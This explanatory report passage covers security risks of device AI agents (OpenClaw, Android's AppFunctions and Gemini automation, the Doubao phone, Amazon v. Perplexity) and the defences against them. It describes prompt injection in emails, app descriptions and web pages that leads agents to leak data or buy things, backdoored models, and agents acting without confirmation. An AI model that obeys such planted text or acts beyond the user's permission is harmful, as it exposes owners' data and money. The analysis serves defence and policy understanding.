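An attacker can also get into an agent through software that its owner already trusts. MemOS is a memory system for agents, with a plugin for OpenClaw. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that an attacker published three malicious versions of the plugin, apparently from a genuine developer's account. The malware ran whenever the OpenClaw gateway started and again when the agent searched its memory. It looked for credentials to services such as GitHub, Amazon's cloud and Stripe, and exposed the user's prompts to the attacker.

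The model played no part in this attack, so even a model that never followed planted instructions would not have prevented it. The security company Socket, which analysed the malware, advised users to return to the last safe version and replace every secret the program could have reached, since a stolen key still works after the plugin is removed.

The servers that connect agents to their tools can also be exposed to attackers. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic. In May, Censys found 12,520 MCP servers on the internet that let anyone connect without credentials, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). The danger depends on the tool, and the count doesn't separate low-risk tools from high-risk ones. A stranger can do little harm through a weather service but might copy a company's database.

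A fully local agent usually gets its answers from a model server, a program such as Ollama or LM Studio that loads a downloaded model and responds to requests from other software. If the owner opens this server to the internet without requiring a login, strangers can run their own prompts on the computer. This is less serious than an open gateway, because the model alone can't read files or run commands. But if the server also lets strangers replace the model, an attacker could install one that returns harmful commands, and the agent might carry them out.

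An attacker could also publish an altered model and wait for people to download it. Some model file formats can contain program code, which may run as soon as the user loads the file. Formats that store only the model's numbers prevent this, but they don't help users detect a model trained to misbehave, for instance when its input contains a certain phrase. A matching checksum, a short code calculated from the file, shows only that the download is the same file the publisher released. Altered models already circulate widely. Thousands of repositories offer models changed so that they no longer refuse requests, although their users want that change.

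### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through planted text only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can influence, and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta", and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* applies it to OpenClaw.

The agent that watches a mailbox can read private letters, receive email from strangers, and send messages. An instruction planted in a stranger's email could make it forward one of the letters. This attack would fail if the agent lacked any one of these three abilities. Every measure in the table except the last restricts at least one of them.

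| Measure | What it takes away | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account or computer for the agent | Private data in the owner's own account | Steal whatever the owner gives the agent, such as mailbox access |
| Container that can't open the owner's folders | Private data outside the container | Steal data and keys inside it |
| Orders accepted only from the owner | Untrusted chat messages | Plant text in emails, files and web pages the agent reads |
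| Read-only access to an account | Sending through that account | Read the account and send its contents another way |
| List of permitted internet destinations | Most ways to send data out | Send data through a permitted service, such as email |
| Model that runs locally | None of the three | Everything that was possible with a cloud model |

Restricting an agent's ability to send data out may be the most practical choice for many users, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside content is much less useful. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports that ZeroClaw, a program that uses OpenClaw's skills, limits which commands can reach the network. The owner still has to decide which destinations to allow, and an agent that answers email has to be able to send it.

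The analysis covers theft, but planted text can also make an agent delete files or buy something without sending private data out. If the gateway is open, an attacker does not need planted text and can give the agent commands directly.

### Separate accounts, containers and limited credentials

If the agent runs under a separate account on the same computer, the operating system can block it from the owner's files. This works only if the agent's account has no administrator rights and the owner hasn't shared private folders with it. OpenClaw's developers recommend that people who don't trust one another use separate gateways, and ideally separate accounts or computers. By default, an agent that runs outside a container can read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway.

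Containers can be stricter, because the owner can also limit their network access and discard them after use. But 39 of the 470 advisories concerned OpenClaw's containers, and two of those were critical. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw didn't enforce the containers' isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on how the owner had set up the container software. OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

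Blocking one tool may achieve nothing if another can do the same job. An owner might block an agent's file-editing tool but leave it access to the command line, which can also edit files. OpenClaw's built-in security audit warns owners about this combination.

Limited credentials help in a different way, because the online service enforces the limit. If an agent's key only allows it to read a calendar, the calendar service will reject a request to delete an appointment, even if an attacker has full control of the computer. The attacker can still read the calendar, and can use a stolen key from another machine until the key expires or the owner cancels it. According to ClawBeat, OpenClaw's new store for secrets doesn't encrypt them on the disk. Encryption would protect them from someone who copied the disk, but perhaps not from malware inside the agent, because the agent must be able to use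 the keys.

Microsoft advises treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials, according to Penligent. It recommends that users try it only in a fully isolated environment, with dedicated low-privilege accounts and a plan for rebuilding the system. An owner who follows this advice can respond to an attack by wiping the machine and revoking a few credentials. But an agent confined this way can't sort the owner's real mailbox or work on her existing files, and each account or folder she adds is another that an attacker could reach.

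## Operating-system permissions, app-store rules and activity records

The owner of a personal computer must set up most of an agent's confinement herself, using separate accounts, containers and limited keys. On a phone, the operating system already keeps apps apart, so the company that controls it can decide how an agent works across apps. For Android that company is Google, which also runs the main app store and supplies the best-known agent. Google has built two official ways for an agent to use other apps. The agent can call actions that the apps offer, or it can operate their screens under the user's supervision.

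### Calling an action instead of tapping a button

AppFunctions is the Android interface through which apps offer named actions to agents. It works on Android 16 and later. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares it with the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools on servers, except that here the app does the work on the phone. Suppose a user asks for a reminder to collect a parcel from work at five o'clock. The request goes through these steps:

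1. The developer of a to-do app has declared an action for creating a task. The declaration describes the action in ordinary language and lists the details it needs, such as a title, a time and a place.
2. Google's software library turns the declaration into a file inside the app, and Android uses the file to index the action.
3. The agent searches the index and receives the action's description. It also checks whether the action is switched on, since an app can disable one or offer it only while a certain screen is open.
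4. The agent's model picks the action and fills in the details from the user's request. The agent then asks Android to run it.
5. Android wakes the to-do app if necessary, and the app's own code creates the task. The app returns the result, or an error explaining what was missing.

One request can involve several apps. In Google's example, a user asks an agent to add the ingredients of a noodle recipe in Lisa's email to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients from the message, and calls the list app to add them. *The Intelligent OS*, Google's February 2026 announcement for developers, gives an example already in use on Samsung's Galaxy S26. A user can ask Gemini for pictures of her cat, and Gemini gets them from Samsung's Gallery app without opening it.

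### Who may call another app's actions

An app can always call the actions it declares itself, but it needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find or run another app's actions. On 30 November 2026, Google still stated that Android grants this permission only to authorised system assistants, and it named only Gemini. Google describes how app developers can apply to have Gemini use their apps' actions, but it doesn't describe an equivalent process for developers of rival agents.

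Google also controls which apps Gemini can reach this way. A developer has to join a preview programme and submit the app through Google's console. Until the connection is published, only listed testers can use it, and only with the version of the app that the developer submitted.

Google's *Android 17 is Here* describes the interface's software library as an alpha version, an early release that may still change. Google had reported in February that Gemini was already using AppFunctions with calendar, notes and task apps from several phone makers. TecnoAndroid therefore went too far in a September commentary when it compared the permission to a security cage with nobody inside, but it is probably right that few other developers have built actions for their apps.

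An app that receives a call can't identify the agent that made it. Android used to pass on the calling app's name and signing certificate, the cryptographic mark that identifies its developer. According to Google's technical reference, *android.app.appfunctions*, Android 17 leaves the name blank and marks the certificate as unknown. The app can tell that the caller is an authorised agent, but it doesn't get the agent identifier that Chan and colleagues wanted services to have. It can switch an action off for every agent but can't use these details to block one agent with a bad record. Google had already urged developers to treat all callers alike so that users get predictable results. The change also makes it harder for an app to favour one company's assistant over another's.

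### What named actions repair and what they leave open

Named actions prevent several of the attacks by other apps on the same phone. A call to a named action has no position on the screen, so a malicious app can't misdirect it by opening a shopping app at the wrong moment. If the agent doesn't take screenshots, it can't be misled by an altered one or by faint text written across one. The agent also passes text directly to the receiving app, without the keyboard broadcast that leaked text in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

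Calls are also easier to supervise than taps, because the controlling program can identify which action the agent has chosen. But the sequence Google describes includes no Android prompt for the user to approve a call, so the action goes ahead unless the agent or the receiving app requests approval.

AppFunctions doesn't prevent prompt injection. In the recipe example, the model reads an email to find the ingredients, and the email's author could have added an instruction. If the agent can also send email, that instruction could make it forward a private message. In Chen and colleagues' tests, planted text in tool responses worked less often than other kinds, but those tests involved outside tools, so the result may not apply to text from the user's own apps.

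Developers write the descriptions of their apps' actions, along with general guidance on using the app, and the agent reads both before it chooses an action. A dishonest developer could in principle also hide instructions there, much as attackers did in OpenClaw skills. The permission doesn't prevent this, because it controls which agents may call the actions, not what developers write about their apps.

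A device agent that uses a cloud model still has to send the recipe email to the model's provider. But it may send less than it would with screenshots, because the email app returns only the messages that match the search, while a screenshot also includes anything else on the screen.

### Operating the screen under supervision

Most apps don't yet offer named actions, so Google also lets Gemini operate their screens. This screen automation requires no work from the app's developer. Gemini uses it only for apps without an official connection.

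The user can set the permission for screen automation to "always allow", "ask every time" or "do not allow". While Gemini works on its virtual display, she can open a live view, take over or stop the task. If she looks at something else, a notification that she can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. Stopping a task doesn't undo what Gemini has already done, so a half-finished order may stay in the cart.

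Gemini hands the task back to the user for some steps, including entering passwords and payment details, signing in, creating an account and completing a transaction. For others, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it asks the user to confirm before doing the step itself.

Google describes these safeguards cautiously. Its help page says Gemini "may pause" for a handover and "aims to ask" for confirmation, and its security post says Gemini is "designed to" require confirmation before a purchase. The help page also warns that Gemini might mistakenly make a purchase without permission, and says the user is responsible for the result. Google doesn't describe a mechanism in Android that would block the final tap if Gemini failed to ask, for instance because an attacker had deceived it.

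Google calls monitoring the most important protection against these risks, but users can't easily monitor a feature that works in the background, even after they have closed the chat. Checking every screen while Gemini completes a task, such as ordering lunch, also saves no time over doing the task oneself.

The list of permitted apps is a firmer limit because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Siddiqui found that Android also checks whether an app's signing certificate matches the Google Play version. A fake app that copies the name of a listed app would fail this check. The check doesn't vet the content inside a genuine app, so a planted review in a listed shopping app would still reach the model.

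The list also affects competition. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Being on the list doesn't guarantee that automation works. Siddiqui found Microsoft Word and Outlook on it, but Gemini couldn't yet operate them.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that screen automation was still in beta in November 2026. According to Kumari's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels*, it had spread to more phones, including Samsung's latest folding models and the Motorola Signature 27. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Task Automation arriva a 134 app, da Uber a Excel* noted that it wasn't available in the European Union, although the list of supported apps already included three for that market. According to Google's help page in June, it was also unavailable to work, school and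 supervised accounts.

Google may be planning to let agents work while the phone is locked. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) describes unreleased text in an Android system app about an agent seeing and operating permitted apps "even if the screen is locked". The user would first have to confirm a PIN to pair the agent with the device. Google may never release the feature. If it does, live view will protect users less, because they would often be away from the phone.

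### Records of what agents did

Android is also getting ways to show users which agents they have and what those agents have been doing. In August, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) described a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*. According to its description, the page lists agents that can read information or act within apps, but the list on their phone was empty. The page reached ordinary Pixel phones with the stable QPR2 update in November, according to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*.

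Google has promised to add a record of AI assistants' activity to Android's Privacy Dashboard, the page that shows which apps have used the camera or location. The record would show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. 9to5Google found an entry for it in a test version of an earlier update, where Google had changed the label from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity". At the end of August, Mehta and AssembleDebug still described the new dashboard as unreleased.

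Such a record would show the woman who ordered blood pressure tablets only that an assistant had used her pharmacy's app the day before. According to Google's description, it wouldn't show which tablets the assistant chose, whether it changed the address or what text it read. If the wrong tablets arrived three days later, the entry would already be gone.

The record may also miss the agents that most need watching, those that run on a PC and control the phone through ADB. The Agents page prompts users to install an agent, which suggests that it covers apps on the phone, and a program on a PC isn't one.

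Android Halo is meant to show an agent's activity as it happens. *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (Sharma, 2026) describes a reserved place in the status bar where an agent can report progress, ask a question or request approval. Google promised it for late 2026.

The table shows how far each of these features had got by the latest report of it.

| Feature | Status |
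|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Part of Android 16 and later; software library in alpha; connection to Gemini in developer preview |
| Gemini's screen automation | Beta on selected phones, November 2026 |
| Automation of 20 more apps | Listed only in Canary, Android's earliest test version |
| Agents page | Released in November 2026 |
| 24-hour record of assistants | Announced; label found in a test version |
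| Android Halo | Announced for late 2026 |
| Automation on a locked phone | Found only in unreleased text, July 2026 |

### Google Play's rule on accessibility services

Developers who can't get Google's system-level permissions have often turned to accessibility services. Since 28 January 2026, Google Play's rules have barred an app from requesting the accessibility interface if it "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions".

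Google's *Preview* of the policy presents this as a clarification of existing rules. The reason it gives is that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge. These dangers are real, and malicious apps have long abused accessibility services.

The rule doesn't ban all automation. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* explains which apps may still act for their users.

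| App | May it act through an accessibility service? |
|---|---|
| General AI agent on Google Play that plans its own steps | No |
| Automation app on Google Play that follows a fixed script written by a person | Yes, for a narrow and clearly understood purpose |
| Verified accessibility tool on Google Play | Yes, even autonomously, if this serves its core purpose of helping people with disabilities |
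| App from outside Google Play | The store's rule doesn't apply |

An app that turns on silent mode whenever the calendar shows a meeting could qualify because it follows a script, but an agent that works out how to cancel the meeting does not qualify. The script-based app must still declare its use of the interface, get Google's approval, explain in the app what data it reads, and obtain the user's consent.

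The exemption for accessibility tools depends on the app's primary purpose. An agent built to help blind people operate their phones could qualify, but a general voice assistant doesn't, even if some people with motor impairments rely on it. Google lists assistants and automation tools among the apps that aren't accessibility tools.

Developers might argue that the rule's wording doesn't cover most device agents, because they start only when a user asks for something and so don't "autonomously initiate" anything. This defence is weak because Google's guidance permits fixed scripts, whose behaviour a person has defined in advance, whereas these agents use a model to choose each tap. It is less clear how the rule applies to an agent that proposes every action and waits for approval, since it still plans but doesn't act without the user's decision.

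### How apps can protect their own screens

Besides the store's rule on what developers may publish, Android 16 has a setting that lets an app protect parts of its own screen. Manuel and Clifford (2025) explain in *Enhancing Android security* that a developer can mark a password field or payment page as sensitive. Accessibility services that haven't declared themselves accessibility tools then can't read or operate that part of the screen, but real screen readers still work. The protection also applies automatically to buttons that a developer has already set to ignore touches when another window covers them.

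This setting could help stop a malicious accessibility service from reading text as an agent types it, an attack for which Zhang and colleagues had no effective fix. Android should hide the text from that service, but only if the banking app's developer has marked the password field. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. A malicious app could also try to get around this protection by falsely declaring itself an accessibility tool. Manuel and Clifford write that Google Play would reject such an app and that Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, would block it on users' phones. Both checks work only if they recognise the false declaration.

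Users can apply a broader block by turning on Android 17's optional Advanced Protection mode, which removes accessibility access from every app without the accessibility-tool label, according to Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* (2026). This stops many malicious apps, but it also stops legitimate third-party agents. Google also planned for Android 17 to start monitoring apps in the second half of 2026 for suspicious behaviour, such as hiding their icons or abusing their accessibility permission.

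These protections treat the phone's own assistant differently from other apps. Android 17 makes most apps wait three hours to read text messages containing one-time login codes, by which time the codes have normally expired. It exempts digital assistants, the user's main messaging app and companion apps for other devices. An assistant that can read messages may see a login code as soon as it arrives. This makes signing in more convenient, but it gives an attacker who controls the assistant a way around a common security check.

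### Do the restrictions push agents towards riskier methods?

Under these restrictions, an independent developer can't get EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS or the permission behind screen automation, and can't use an accessibility service in a Google Play app that plans its own actions. To operate other apps on the phone, the developer has to either distribute the agent outside the store, known as sideloading, or have a computer control the phone through ADB. Google's restrictions might therefore make users less safe by pushing them to install apps that no store has checked or to leave debugging on.

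All five independent agent projects that Zhang and colleagues tested relied on ADB, and TecnoAndroid describes it as the usual method for outside developers, though without naming any. But this doesn't show that Google's rule led them to use it. *From Assistants to Adversaries* had already reported attacks on two of these projects in 2025, before the rule took effect. Researchers also have their own reason to choose ADB, because it lets them run the controlling program on a PC, where it is easier to change and doesn't need any store's approval.

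Commercial developers can avoid both sideloading and debugging by running the agent in the cloud, as the makers of Claude Duet and Meta Muse do. Google's restrictions may therefore push products for ordinary users towards the cloud more than towards ADB. Running the agent in the cloud avoids the security problems of an open debugging connection, but users lose the privacy of a fully local agent.

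The strongest evidence of displacement would be agents that left Google Play after January 2026 and then gained users elsewhere. Without such evidence, the argument accurately describes developers' remaining options, but its claim about what users have done is unproven. Sideloading has also become slightly safer, because the November update lets users permit a single installation from outside official stores instead of granting lasting permission.

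Google could reduce the pressure by giving vetted third-party agents their own permission. Google describes Android as an open platform where other developers can build agents. Sameer Samat, who heads Android at Google, promised that Halo would have an interface for "whatever agent you choose", according to FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026). But as Google has described it, Halo lets an agent communicate with its user, such as by showing its progress in the status bar, and doesn't let it press buttons in other apps. Triggs (2026), in *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become*, asked whether Google's plans offered only an illusion of choice. That suspicion is reasonable as long as Google's own agent has access that its rivals can't apply for, though EU interoperability duties may yet force Google to open that access more widely.

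### Apple and Microsoft

Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions is App Intents, which it introduced in 2022. An app declares actions, and Apple's own software, such as Siri and the Shortcuts app, finds and runs them. According to Apple's developer documentation, an app can require that the phone be unlocked before an action runs, or ask the user to confirm the action. The developer can therefore build the confirmation into the action, so that a deceived agent can't skip it.

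Apple gives ordinary iPhone apps no general way to read and operate other apps' screens, so a third-party agent has to work through its own app, the web or whatever the user sets up in Shortcuts. On the Mac, by contrast, a program can view the screen and control other programs once the user has allowed both in the privacy settings. These permissions cover far more than one task, and they apply in the same way to AI agents and older automation tools.

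The experimental agent features that Microsoft documented for Windows 11 in late 2025 gave each agent its own Windows account and a separate desktop session, where it could work while the user did something else. Security specialists recommend a similar separate account for OpenClaw, but here Windows set it up. The features were off by default, and only an administrator could switch them on. The agent could ask for access to a few common folders, such as Documents and Downloads, but didn't automatically get access to the rest of the user's files.

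Separate accounts also allow better records, because Windows may log an agent's file changes as the user's if both share an account. Microsoft made it a design principle that people should be able to tell an agent's actions from a user's. The company also warned that text hidden in a document or on a screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware.

Microsoft's protections apply to agents that use this workspace. A user who installs OpenClaw in the ordinary way can still run it under their own account, where it can open everything they can. Android's app isolation, by contrast, applies to every app on the phone, whether or not the app's developer wants it.

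### Whittaker's objection

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, objects to giving agents this kind of access at all. At the SXSW conference in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and messages the user's friends. She said it would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app, with something close to full control of the device, and would almost certainly send what it read to a server for processing. She warned that this would break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

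The messaging app Signal encrypts each message so that only the sender and recipient can read it, but the phone has to decrypt the message to display it. From then on, the message's privacy depends on the operating system preventing other software from reading Signal's screen. An agent with system privileges can read the message there without breaking the encryption. The recipient may have agreed to this, but the sender may not know that an agent is involved.

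Google's security post discusses many of the same issues as Whittaker, though it isn't addressed to her. Google emphasises that Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to, and works only in the apps they allow. The company also promises that Gemini's activity will be visible and that outsiders will audit important parts of its security software, some of which it has published as open source.

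These limits partly address the objection. Gemini's screen automation has far less than full control of the phone, since it covers only the apps on Google's list. Whittaker's description fits an agent like OpenClaw on a personal computer much better. But Google keeps the list on its servers and can extend it at any time, so the barrier now depends partly on one company's decision.

Google's reply is weaker on where the data goes. Its post links special data protections, such as Private Compute Core, a closed-off part of Android, to features that make unprompted suggestions, like Magic Cue. For many other features, it refers to the infrastructure that already protects Google's products. Screen automation relies on a cloud model, so a user who lets Gemini open an app also sends Google whatever the app shows during the task, including other people's words.

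Named actions could preserve more of the separation Whittaker wants to keep. A messaging app could offer an action for sending a message but none for reading the conversation. An agent could then tell the user's friends about the concert without seeing anything they had written. This works only if the agent can't open the app and read the conversation on the screen.

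## How apps and online services admit or refuse device agents

Most of the consequential things people ask agents to do are completed on someone else's server. An agent can delete a file or change a phone setting by itself, but it needs a bank to move money, a shop to accept an order and an airline to issue a ticket. Services therefore have some control over even a fully local agent, as Chan and colleagues foresaw. For example, a messaging company decides which actions its app offers to agents, and its servers can also block a message that an agent has typed on the screen.

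A service can control only what passes through it. A bank can refuse a transfer, but it can't easily stop an agent from copying a balance off the screen into an email. A service that can't tell an agent's harmless requests from its dangerous ones may also lock out both the agent and the customer, as WeChat did in China in December 2025.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, the Chinese phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153 with an AI agent, ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant, built into its operating system. Users could ask it aloud to place an order, manage a booking, track a parcel or answer a message, and it would move between apps to do so. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that the phone cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and that only developers and people in the industry could buy it at first.

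The assistant had a system-level permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send touches and key presses to any app as if they came from the phone's screen and buttons. Android grants it only to software that carries the system's own signature, so ByteDance could not have obtained it without ZTE's cooperation. Experts told Li and colleagues that the permission also let the assistant read the screen. Standard Android requires separate privileges for that, so the assistant almost certainly had those as well.

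Within days, WeChat logged out users who ran it through the assistant and showed them a message about an abnormal login environment. Tencent's WeChat is China's main messaging app, and people also use it for payments, bookings and shopping. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users in their apps to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the phone, according to Sacks.

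ByteDance's Doubao team replied on 3 December that the assistant involved no malicious hacking. The team acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission but said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent. It also said the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity, and that ByteDance did not store screen content in the cloud or train models on it.

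Even so, ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and on 5 December it announced limits on the assistant's use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and for collecting the rewards that apps give to active users. The assistant could still operate many other apps, but no longer some of the ones that people in China use most.

A widely shared video made the privacy promise harder to accept by showing a user's bank balance on the phone and on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. If the video was genuine, the balance had left the phone, probably through ByteDance's servers. Most users would not have expected it to appear anywhere else, though this doesn't prove that ByteDance stored the balance or used it for training.

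### Fraud prevention or protection of market position

The banks had a good security reason to object. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A criminal who controls a phone remotely also reads its screen and taps its buttons, as the agent does, so a bank that ignored this activity on the Nubia M153 might miss a theft. The banks also had less to gain commercially from objecting than Tencent or Alibaba did, since they don't depend on advertising or on keeping shoppers in their apps.

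WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action against the assistant and that its security controls might have reacted automatically. The error message is consistent with this explanation. An automatic system could easily flag injected touches as a sign of a stolen account, without anyone at Tencent deciding to exclude a competitor.

But Tencent and Alibaba also had a lot to lose. If people order food or buy clothes by talking to ByteDance's assistant, they spend less time looking at other companies' home pages, recommendations and advertisements. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at a forum in Beijing that the phone had taken a bite of someone else's cake and might want all of it. Zhou Jingping, the chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, told Li and colleagues that internet companies regard user data as their lifeline and are reluctant to give other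 companies' software such high privileges.

Reports from a few weeks before the launch also support the commercial explanation. WeChat users said that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant, Celia, from starting calls. Starting a call at the user's request carries much less risk of fraud than moving money, so if Tencent did block Celia, security alone doesn't explain why.

Alipay doesn't object to agents in general, since its own portal, Zhixiabao, lets them order food and use financial services inside Alipay. It may prefer this arrangement because it can limit each action and check who asked for it, or because the customer stays inside Alipay. One way to distinguish these motives would be to check whether a service admits a competitor's agent that meets the same security requirements as its own agent.

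WeChat and phone makers could also let their assistants communicate instead of having the phone's assistant operate WeChat's screen. If a user asked the phone's assistant to tell a friend she was running late, it would pass the request to WeChat's assistant, which would send the message. The phone maker's software would not have to read the conversation, and Tencent could refuse requests it considered risky. Tencent would also still decide which phone makers could take part.

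Chinese services differed in their support for agents by March 2026. Sacks found that the map app Gaode and the office app Feishu supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, while the delivery company Meituan did not. Just after the Doubao phone launched, industry contacts had told her in Beijing that regulators were watching how people used it before deciding whether to intervene.

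On the day of the launch, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, an industry body, issued guidelines barring agents from imitating a user to get around another app's verification. The committee favoured "dual authorisation", in which both the user and the app agree to what the agent does, but acknowledged that a robust system would take time to build.

### How a service tells an agent from a person

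A cloud agent is often easy to notice because its requests come from a data centre, while few human customers' requests do. A device agent works from the owner's usual phone and internet address, in an account where the owner has already signed in, so the service has to look for other signs.

| Sign | What the service checks | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declared identity | The name that the software gives itself | The agent can leave it out or give a browser's name |
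| Input patterns | Timing, pressure and movement of taps and typing | The controlling program can imitate a person, and some people use assistive software |
| Device attestation | Whether the phone runs approved software | An agent built into a genuine phone is approved software |
| Phone settings | Whether an accessibility service or debugging is on | A first-party agent needs neither, and many people have a good reason to use them |
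| Account and network | Whether the device, address and login are familiar | They all belong to the owner |

A browser identifies itself with a line of text, the user-agent string, sent with each request. Websites use this string to recognise some automated visitors. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (November 2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT sends when it fetches live information for someone. Such a rule works only on software that identifies itself accurately. A cloud-model device agent that works through an ordinary browser can send the same string that the browser sends when a person is using it.

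Apps can look for signs of an agent in its input patterns, even if the agent doesn't identify itself. A finger touches an area of the screen, moves slightly and lifts after a varying time, while a simple program may tap the exact centre of every button for the same number of milliseconds. An agent may also pause for several seconds before each step while its model runs, a pattern that is noticeable over twenty steps.

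A developer can disguise most of the input patterns that suggest an agent by varying the position and length of each tap. A service that checks for these patterns also risks mistaking people for agents. Someone who operates a phone by voice or with a single switch may pause often and send very regular taps, and a password manager fills in a form faster than anyone can type.

If agents are uncommon, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people than agents. Suppose that 50 of a shop's 10,000 daily visits come from agents, and that its detector catches 96% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 48 agents and about 100 people, so if the shop blocked every flagged visit, about two thirds of those it turned away would be people. These numbers are hypothetical, but any shop has to weigh stopping agents against turning away people before it blocks visits automatically.

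Device attestation, which the next section explains, gives a service cryptographic evidence of the software on a phone. A service could use it to detect a modified operating system, but not to tell whether a person or an agent is operating the phone. On the Nubia M153, for example, the agent was part of the maker's official software. A service could refuse that model altogether, but this would also block owners who never used the agent.

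An app on the phone can check more than a website can. An Android banking app can detect whether debugging is on and which accessibility services are running, and refuse to continue. These checks would block many of the third-party agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. They would also block blind customers who use a screen reader, unless the bank made exceptions for recognised accessibility tools.

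For risky actions, checking that the owner is present may work better than trying to detect an agent. Before a large transfer, a bank could show the amount and recipient on the approval screen and ask for a fingerprint or face scan. A fully local agent can't supply its owner's face, but some assistants can read text messages, so a code sent by text is much weaker protection. The check also depends on the owner reading the screen, and people who approve ten payments a day may stop reading it.

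### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over an agent that didn't declare itself concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The assistant is therefore a device agent that works inside a browser and uses a model in the cloud.

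Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when the assistant was active and let Amazon block it. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately avoiding identification and putting customers' data at risk. It pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued in November.

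Both explanations for the Doubao blocks came up again in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Amazon's complaint cited reports of attacks on Comet, including one in which its assistant visited a phishing site and asked the user for bank details, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Sriram and Nair (2025) reported Perplexity's reply that it kept users' credentials on their own devices and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. They also reported that Amazon was developing a similar tool, Buy For Me, that lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app.

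Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what Amazon had authorised, and obtained information from it. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Perplexity's Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and that the customer's permission was probably not enough. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes whether the customer's permission is enough as a central question in the case.

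The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The browser on the customer's machine contacted Amazon, and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the browser. The law applies to a person or company that gains access, and the assistant was a tool, so on these facts the customer accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

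Amazon had relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it and had concentrated on authorisation. He also rejected a simple comparison between Comet's assistant and passive software that only records pages its user has opened, since the assistant does more than that.

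The court was also cautious because the Act is mainly a criminal law, so judges read any ambiguity in it against liability. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop for them might count as accomplices. Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the customer had chosen to use the assistant. Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the reported risks, according to Perplexity, and only one of his examples involved a shopping site other than Amazon, with none involving Amazon itself.

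The court decided the case on who had accessed Amazon, so it did not have to decide whether a customer's permission overrides a shop's objection. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. A shop in the Ninth Circuit's territory can therefore block an agent or close an account, but it will find it hard to use hacking law against the supplier of an agent that works through the customer's own computer.

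Much of an agent's legal risk depends on where its parts run. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents whose servers contact a website directly carry more legal risk, because the court did not rule on that situation. A fully local agent should be in a stronger legal position than Comet, since its supplier might not receive screenshots or send instructions. But no court has ruled on such an agent, and the contract between the shop and its customer would still apply.

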